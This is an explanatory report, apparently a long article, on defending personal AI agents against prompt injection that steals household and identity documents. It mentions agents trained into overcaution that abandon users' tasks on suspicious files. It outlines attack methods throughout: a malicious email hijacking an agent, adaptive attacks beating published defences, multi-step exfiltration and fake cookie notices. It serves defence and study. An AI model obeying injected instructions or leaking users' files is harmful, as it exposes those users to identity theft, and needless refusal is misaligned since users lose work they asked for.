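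The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each response against the ranking, reduced this to 7.1%. The test favoured the defence, because the tasks were of the same kinds as those in training and none involved stealing a file.

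Attackers can also exploit a ranking of instructions by pretending to have authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research in which claims of expertise were enough to override the ranking in deployed models.

### Training on simulated attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model and trains it to carry on with the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser:

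1. An attacker model proposes an injection, such as the text of a malicious email.
2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. Its training rewards it for attacks that work.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the successful attacks, giving priority to those that still fool the current version.

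In one attack found this way, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads a malicious email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI gave the retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025.

OpenAI's attacker model has an advantage over a criminal because it can see the agent's private reasoning. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar advantage on Google's models. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when the attacker could read it. A company can therefore find some attacks that outsiders would miss.

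OpenAI's account of the Atlas update doesn't include success rates from before and after it. OpenAI later trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that after training with GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injection. Attacks through malicious files are indirect, so the improvement against them could be larger or smaller.

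Training on more attacks doesn't always give a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy failed on 11.

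A gap of eight tasks could be partly due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the more productive tool had mostly reworded a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else.

Adversarial training can also make an agent too cautious. Some agents learn to quit whenever a file looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task undone. The same researchers tried to avoid this by rewarding their attack tool for finding new techniques and training the agent to check that each action served the user's request. Their agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original. Attackers with about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

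### Screening files before the model reads them

A classifier is a separate program, usually a small language model, that reads a file before the agent does and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. Its developer trains it on examples of harmless text and known attacks. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent's program blocks the file or warns the user. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless files.

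A classifier is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. Its main weakness is that it judges the text without knowing much about the user's situation. A sentence asking the reader to send a payslip to a certain address could be an attack or a real request from a mortgage broker. Even when the classifier is right, blocking the whole file can keep necessary information from the user, such as the due date of a genuine gas bill in which someone has hidden an instruction.

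Kao and colleagues tested 18 detectors on the installation guides in ReadSecBench. Twelve were scanners from the LLM Guard toolkit, which the researchers class as rule-based. The other six were general language models, which they asked whether each file was safe. The table shows the share of files each detector flagged.

| Detector | Harmless file | Instruction in the file | Instruction in a linked file |
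|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anonymize (scanner) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode (scanner) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (scanner) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection (scanner) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The other eight scanners caught no attacks, but several were designed to detect other things, such as rude language or the names of competitors. The scanners with high detection rates flagged almost everything. BanSubstrings looked for words including "test" and "hello", which are common in software documentation. Anonymize looks for names, email addresses and account numbers, so it would probably flag most of a household folder too. The scanner made for prompt injection flagged harmless and malicious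 files equally often, so its warnings did not help distinguish between them.

Kao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of detector is reliable, but GPT-4o and o3 did well when the instruction was in the file itself. They mostly failed when it was behind a link, perhaps because the text they screened contained little to detect. An agent could screen each linked page when opening it. The two models were also old and had only a one-line prompt, and the researchers expect a more detailed prompt to catch more. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 10%, so small differences between detectors may not mean much.

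### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if few files are malicious. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million files, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. A flagged file would therefore have less than a 1% chance of being malicious.

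Someone who gives this agent sixty harmless household papers has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If the agent blocks flagged files, it will sometimes leave out a legitimate bill. If it asks the user whether to open them, the user will soon learn that the warnings are nearly always wrong and may approve a file that contains a real attack.

To raise only one false alarm for each correct one, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless files. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. A detector that flagged none of ReadSecBench's 500 harmless files could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. A developer can reduce false alarms by having a stronger model review the flagged files, which is practical because there are few of them, but this review won't catch attacks the first detector missed.

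The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption. If the true share is lower, the ratio of false alarms to true ones is even higher.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a defence, like a model, look better than it is. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore used adaptive attackers to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The original publications reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

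The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on four of the defences against prompt injection. The last row comes from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence.

| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the request | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
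| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 28% | *AutoDojo* |

Nasr and colleagues also attacked PIGuard and succeeded 71% of the time, so the success rate of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker and the test as well as the defence. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated all 40 challenges.

These attackers had advantages that a thief might lack. The automated attacker could see how confident a classifier was about each attempt, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of protection because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. That could matter a lot if most criminals buy ready-made tools like those Proofpoint found.

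Models have improved since then. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that fewer than 1% of the attacks people devised for an earlier public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In November 2026, they tested whether 16 AI agents that shared notes could do better. The agents had 320 attempts in total at each of 100 scenarios.

The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted throughout in 66% of scenarios. Three older Gemini models did so in 1–10%, and three Chinese open-weight models did so in 1% each.

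These figures probably overstate the risk of file theft. The attacker only had to make the model do something harmless that the user hadn't asked for, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. A model that would do that might still refuse to upload a passport scan. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether a model would follow instructions from the wrong source when it couldn't reject them as dangerous. They also turned off Google's other defences. In a smaller test with malicious goals and those defences on, a similar attacker using a weaker model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with up to 25 attempts at each.

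The attacker's ability made a large difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in at least 99% of scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, the figure fell to 87%. A defence that holds today may therefore weaken as better models become available to attackers.

### Whether partial protection is enough

OpenAI and Willison agree that training and filters will always miss some attacks, but they disagree about how much those defences are worth.

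In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot dishonest customers but also limits refund amounts, because some customers will still deceive the worker. OpenAI thinks classifiers usually miss the most developed injections, since detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack from 2025, written as a routine follow-up about staff records, worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI therefore wants systems to limit the harm when a model is fooled, although it says ChatGPT's safety training makes the model refuse in most cases OpenAI knows of.

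Willison is more sceptical of the training and filters themselves. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a response to a statement by OpenAI's security chief, Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade, just as stopping 95% is. Willison also worries that several imperfect layers can give users a false sense of security.

OpenAI replies that finding attacks early and updating quickly makes them more expensive and reduces the harm to users. Willison likes one part of this, OpenAI's ability to watch for new attacks across all its users. That monitoring doesn't help the people an attack reaches first.

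Who is right depends partly on how the attacker works. Suppose 10,000 agents each read a malicious file, and a filter stops 99% of them. If the files are varied and their senders haven't tested them against the filter, about 100 get through. If all 10,000 are copies of one file that a thief has tested, the filter may stop none of them, and the number of victims depends on how quickly the company notices.

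The argument about cost is stronger for identity theft than for some other crimes, because a stolen identity sells for little. If a working attack costs $10,000 to develop, a thief has to sell about 290 sets of identity papers at $35 each to break even, or 2,000 at $5. A thief who wants a company's secrets might recover the money from one victim. Raising the cost of attacks may therefore protect households better than businesses, as long as stronger models don't bring the cost back down.

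Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with an open-weight model benefits less from fast central updates, because no single company can monitor all those agents for a spreading attack. The open-weight models that Kurakin and colleagues tested were also among the easiest to fool.

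## Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach, send and cause

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no company watching for a spreading attack, but they can limit which folders the agent can open and which addresses it can contact. These limits still hold after a malicious file has hijacked the model, because ordinary software enforces them. However, each limit also prevents the agent from doing something useful.

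### Narrow file grants

The simplest limit is to give the agent a folder that contains only what the job requires. Someone who wants a year's gas bills added up can copy the bills into a new folder, connect it, and disconnect it when the agent finishes. If one of the bills contains an instruction to find a passport scan, the agent will find only gas bills in the folder. Working on copies also protects the originals if the agent changes or deletes something.

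But the user has to find the papers first, which is often the reason for using an agent. A narrow grant also doesn't protect the papers inside the folder, and people forget to revoke it. Apple's planned folder choices for Mac apps will make narrow grants easier to give, but won't cancel broad ones users gave earlier.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, three participants preferred to keep an agent within a particular file or folder. Participants also found the same permission acceptable for one task and unacceptable for another. Limiting an agent to a folder made for one job can reflect that difference, unlike a permanent setting such as Full Disk Access.

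### Sandboxes and allowlists

A narrow grant limits what a hijacked agent can read, and a sandbox with an allowlist limits where it can send what it has read. The safest allowlist is empty. The agent's code can then sort and convert files and add up the numbers in them, but it can't contact anything outside the sandbox.

Most jobs need at least a few addresses, and data could leave through any of them. After the theft from Claude Cowork through an approved address, Anthropic began checking whose account an upload was for. A good allowlist entry therefore specifies both the address and what the agent may do there. The same rules have to cover any service that fetches or sends things for the sandbox, since the domain lookups in ChatGPT and the file-copying service in Copilot Cowork both carried data past a sandbox that blocked direct connections.

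An agent that browses the web can't have a short allowlist. Its user can instead split the work between a session with private papers but no web access and a session with web access but no papers. Neither session has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, as long as no private data passes from the first to the second. An agent with memory shared between sessions could carry that data across without the user noticing.

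Some products have a setting for this kind of restriction. *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT in June to curb data theft through prompt injection. For the persistent agents it runs itself, OpenAI combines a sandbox with automatic review, monitoring and a separate identity for the agent. A separate identity, like the separate account in Windows 11, can give the agent fewer rights than its user has.

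Even a sandbox with no internet access doesn't keep the user's files entirely on their computer if the model runs elsewhere, because the agent's program still sends the text of each file to the company that hosts the model. The sandbox protects the user from the attacker, but the user still has to trust that company.

### Approval before sensitive actions

Many agents ask the user before sending a message, deleting a file or running a command, because the user knows things that a sandbox can't check, such as whether they want to send a payslip to a particular mortgage broker. This works only if the user reads the request and can understand it.

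Many people apparently don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of survey respondents believed that they did. The true share may be lower, since people tend to overrate their own care. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The respondents were software practitioners, who are better placed than most people to understand an agent's requests.

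The same study cites a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears, because most requests are legitimate and someone who read every one closely would also approve nearly all of them. The overall approval rate doesn't show how often people approve malicious requests, which is the rate that matters.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had run with automatic approval, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few that also involved automatic approval, the prompt hadn't told the user enough to decide. For example, a prompt might show a short, routine-looking command to run a setup script, and approving it would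 also approve everything inside the script. The reports come from people whose agents had already gone wrong, so they help explain why approval fails but don't show how often.

The researchers conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts push people towards approving everything. A product that asks about every tool call may therefore be less safe than one that asks only before sending data out. A useful prompt would name the file and the recipient in ordinary words, such as "Send passport.pdf to an address you have never written to?" Most people can answer that question, but few could judge a line of code that does the same thing.

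Attackers can also split a theft into steps that look harmless. PromptArmor did this by having Copilot Cowork create download links and then put them in a message. An approval prompt that shows only the current step won't reveal the theft. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that shows what the requested action and the earlier ones would achieve together. For the Copilot attack, the screen might show that the message would give an outside server access to eleven of the user's documents.

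Users can also make some of these decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an assistant that takes standing rules from the user and either applies them automatically or uses them to decide when to ask. For example, a user might let it move files within a folder freely but require it to ask before attaching one to an email. Such rules would reduce the number of permission prompts, but the user has to think of the dangerous cases beforehand.

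### Checks on each tool call

Software can make some of these decisions without the user. A program between the model and its tools inspects each tool call and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. The program checks what the agent is about to do, so it doesn't have to detect whether a file contains an attack.

Zhao and colleagues added such a check to OpenClaw and repeated their attacks. Their defence has two layers. The first scans text for known patterns before the model reads it, such as instructions to ignore earlier ones or reveal secrets. It only raises warnings. The second checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it for human review. The decision depends on the tool, the details of the request, any warnings from the first layer and whether the session has already taken in untrusted content. A command that lists a folder can therefore be treated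 differently from one that reads a password file or sends data out.

The researchers used general rules for common dangers and added seven specific to the computer they were protecting, including one for the cryptocurrency wallet's recovery details. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, attacks succeeded in 27.2% of the 169 cases without the defence and in none with it. The group chat attacks had all succeeded without the defence. The model may still have treated a stranger's message as coming from its user, but the second layer stopped the action that followed.

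In a test of 123 harmless tasks, which produced 899 tool calls, the defence sent eight calls for review and blocked one, an interruption rate of 1.00%. At that rate, a folder-sorting job with 200 tool calls would have about two interruptions, few enough for a user to read.

Zhao and colleagues caution that they designed the rules for the attacks in their own benchmark, so the result doesn't show general protection. They tested the defence with only one model. Many of the tools in the harmless tasks fell outside their seven special rules, and they expect more interruptions on a computer with more sensitive material. A household folder would probably cause more interruptions, since almost every file in it is private.

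The zero also depends on counting attacks as stopped when the defence sent them to a person for review, since the action hadn't run. In a home, somebody would still have to refuse the action, and a person used to approving requests without reading them could let the attack through.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In the defences so far, the same model reads both the user's request and the stranger's text. A more radical approach uses two models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads the stranger's text. Willison proposed this in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

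Suppose a user asks an agent to email their accountant the total of this year's childcare receipts. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the parts that would handle this request:

1. A planner, which is a language model, sees the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that lists the receipts, gets the amount from each, adds the amounts, finds the accountant's address in the user's contacts and sends the total. The planner never sees a receipt.
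2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs an amount, the interpreter gives the receipt to a reader. This is a second language model, and it has no tools. It returns the amount, and the interpreter stores it.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to each stored value, recording such things as where it came from and who may receive it. When the program combines values, the labels carry over to the result.
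5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might be that the agent can email private data only to an address from the user's contacts.

If a receipt contains an instruction to find and upload a passport scan, the reader may well be fooled. But it can't open or send anything, and the program has no step that looks for a passport, so the worst it can do is return a wrong amount. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to teams of agents, untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. This holds however persuasive the text is and however often an attacker rewords it.

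The labels are meant to stop data injection, such as a forged email that gives a false new address for the user's accountant. The plan already includes sending the tax return, so the attacker doesn't need to add a step. The label shows that the address came from an email and not from the user's contacts, so the interpreter can apply a rule that blocks the message. But accountants sometimes change their email address, so the rule will either block some legitimate requests or send them to the user for approval.

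The design also struggles when a file determines what the agent has to do. If a user asks the agent to fill in a form "according to the notes on page two", the planner can't write the steps without reading the notes, which it isn't allowed to do.

In the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs involving email, banking and similar services. The same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. The loss was small for such a strong guarantee, but the tasks were fairly simple. Plans averaged about five tool calls, and every tool had a clear purpose, such as sending an email.

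Using a computer through its screen is much harder to plan in advance. A click can open a menu, delete a file or approve a payment, depending on what is under the pointer, and the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes out what to do in each situation the agent might meet. Before each action, the reader describes the screen, and a second check compares the description with what the plan specifies. The interpreter then chooses the matching branch. If a cookie notice covers the page, for example, the agent closes it before continuing. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

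They tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically graded tasks without the defence. With it, the agent solved 62 of those 109 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28%) on a single attempt.

The single-attempt figure is the better guide for a personal agent, because an agent that may already have paid a bill or sent a form shouldn't simply start again, as it could after failing to change a font. The researchers limited the undefended agent to 15 steps to save time and money. The same model's published score with 50 steps was much higher, so the real gap could be larger.

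The loss was smaller for a weaker open model, UI-TARS, which solved 60 of the 339 graded tasks without the defence and 51 on a single attempt with it. The researchers also report that the defence improved this model's performance by 19%, but that figure is based on three attempts by the defended agent. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that companies usually charge for, so the defence would nearly double the running cost.

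These results date from January 2026, and planners have improved a great deal since. Foerster and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the planner's ability and little on which model read the screen, so they expect better models to narrow the gap without a change in design. That seems likely for tasks whose steps a good planner can foresee, but no planner can foresee content it hasn't seen, such as the notes on page two.

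An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to close any cookie notice, so when the reader reported one, the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code didn't reliably prevent this kind of attack, and neither did asking a second model to confirm what the reader had seen.

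The researchers left out CaMeL's labels and rules because these are hard to apply to a click, which has no fixed meaning. The guarantee for screen use is therefore narrower than the one for email and files. It should still prevent many thefts, because if the plan never opens the Downloads folder or uploads a file, a fake notice can't make the agent do either. An attacker has much more opportunity when the plan already involves uploading documents, as in a mortgage application.

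### Protections in dots

OpenAI's dots combine several of these limits. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot, Custom Rules that the user sets, and a separate check before the dot acts. Since December 2, dots can also sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026) reviews the protections for those logins described in OpenAI's help pages.

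If a login comes from the password manager 1Password, the user approves it there and the model never sees the password. The user can also type a password into a special form that sends it straight to the dot's browser. A hijacked dot therefore can't reveal a password supplied either way. But the user approves the login only once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. An attacker who hijacked it during that time wouldn't need the password to read the account's contents.

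OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and designs dots to ask before a payment or booking. These rules are well suited to preventing direct financial loss but less suited to preventing identity theft, because a thief who wants a tax return or bank statement only needs the dot to read it and send a copy. The separate check would catch this only if it recognised the transfer as unwanted. OpenAI says its defences against hidden instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

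Several decisions are left to the user:

- Which apps to connect, including any mailbox that holds identity papers.
- Which websites the dot may open. The choices include "Always ask" and "Always allow", and OpenAI advises against the second.
- Where to keep passwords. The protections don't cover a password in a chat or a document, so a spreadsheet of passwords in a connected cloud drive remains exposed.
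- Whether to check the Activity view, which lists what the dot has done.
- When to sign the dot out of a site, by clearing the cookies in its browser settings.

Users have less control over memory. A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, and its user can't view or delete them individually. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't erase what the dot already has. Keeping private papers and web browsing in separate sessions is therefore less effective, because the dot may remember details from one when it works on the other.

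### Help with a tax return

Suppose someone in the United States wants an agent to draft a tax return. They have a wage form from an employer, interest statements from two banks, childcare receipts and last year's return. The table shows what access an agent might request and what the user would lose by refusing it.

| Access | Needed for the draft? | What the user loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
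| A folder with copies of these papers | Yes | The agent can't do the job |
| The rest of Documents and Downloads | No | The agent can't look for a missing form |
| The mailbox | No | The user has to save attachments and write to the accountant |
| The web | No, if the user first downloads the official instructions | The agent can't look up an unexpected question or fetch a form from the employer's site |
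| The tax-filing account | No | The user has to enter the figures and submit the return |

The agent can't prepare the tax return without access to private data, so that part of the lethal trifecta has to stay. The user can reduce exposure to untrusted content by downloading statements directly from the banks and leaving out any tax checklist or skill file from a stranger. Some exposure remains because the childcare receipts came from somebody else and might have arrived by email.

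Outward communication is the capability to remove, because the agent doesn't need it to draft the tax return, and without it a hijacked agent can't send the papers to a thief. The user can still ask general tax questions in a separate session that has no access to the folder and no shared memory. This takes more effort than telling one agent to do everything, especially for people with complicated returns, who would benefit most from the help.

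The user may not be able to block every way data could leak. The agent's final message could still leak data through a picture if the app loads pictures from outside addresses. The user can at least avoid clicking links in the reply, since the draft doesn't require any.

A malicious receipt could also lead the agent to change the draft without sending anything, for example by entering the thief's bank account for the refund. The user should compare the account number with their own bank statement and the main figures with the original forms. This takes a few minutes and would also catch ordinary mistakes.

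### After the files are taken

Someone who discovers that an agent has sent out their documents should first pause the agent and disconnect its accounts, while keeping the suspicious file and any log. They can't get the documents back, but they can make them less useful to a thief. Each of the main measures deals with a different kind of fraud, and those below follow US rules.

| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
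|---|---|---|
| Signing out all sessions and changing passwords | Further use of stolen cookies and passwords | New accounts, or use of information the thief has already copied |
| Credit freeze | Most new loans and cards that require a credit check | Takeover of existing accounts, tax fraud, and accounts opened without a credit check |
| Identity Protection PIN from the tax office | Electronic federal tax returns filed in the victim's name without the PIN | Loans, account takeovers and fraudulent benefit claims |
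| Replacement of documents | Use of a cancelled card, or of an old passport number where a company checks it | Use of a name, date of birth or Social Security number |

Ending open sessions comes first because a thief can use a working session cookie immediately. Some sites leave sessions open after a password change, so it's safer to also use the "sign out everywhere" option. Mascellino reports that OpenAI added a control called Active Sessions to ChatGPT in June 2026. The email account matters most, because whoever controls it can reset other passwords. The owner should also check it for forwarding rules that send copies of new mail to somebody else, since these can keep working after a password change. Connections between a cloud drive and other apps can also keep working, so the owner has to remove them separately.

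A credit freeze prevents most lenders from seeing a person's credit report, and few will lend without seeing it. It's free, but the person has to request it from each of the three main credit agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. When asked online or by phone, an agency must apply a freeze within one business day and lift it within an hour. The person will usually need to have the freeze lifted before applying for a loan. Parents can also freeze the credit of a child under 16, which is worth doing if the stolen papers include a tax return that lists the child. In Britain, people can pay for Cifas's Protective Registration, which prompts its member organisations to make extra checks on applications in that person's name.

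The Identity Protection PIN is a six-digit number that the IRS, the US tax agency, gives to taxpayers who verify their identity. The IRS rejects an electronic return that uses their Social Security number without the PIN, and examines paper returns without it more closely. The PIN changes every year, so a thief can't use the one on last year's return but could use the current one. The user in the tax example should therefore keep the current PIN out of the agent's folder and enter it only when submitting the return.

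People can set up a credit freeze and a tax PIN before anything goes wrong, which is especially useful against theft through an agent because the victim may not notice the theft. Neither measure interferes with the agent's ordinary work.

Replacing documents often gives only limited protection. A new payment card makes the old number useless. A new passport has a new number, but a company that looks only at the image may still accept a scan of the old passport. A replacement driving licence often keeps the same number. The Social Security Administration gives people a new number only in limited circumstances, generally when misuse continues after the person has tried everything else, and the old number stays linked to their records.
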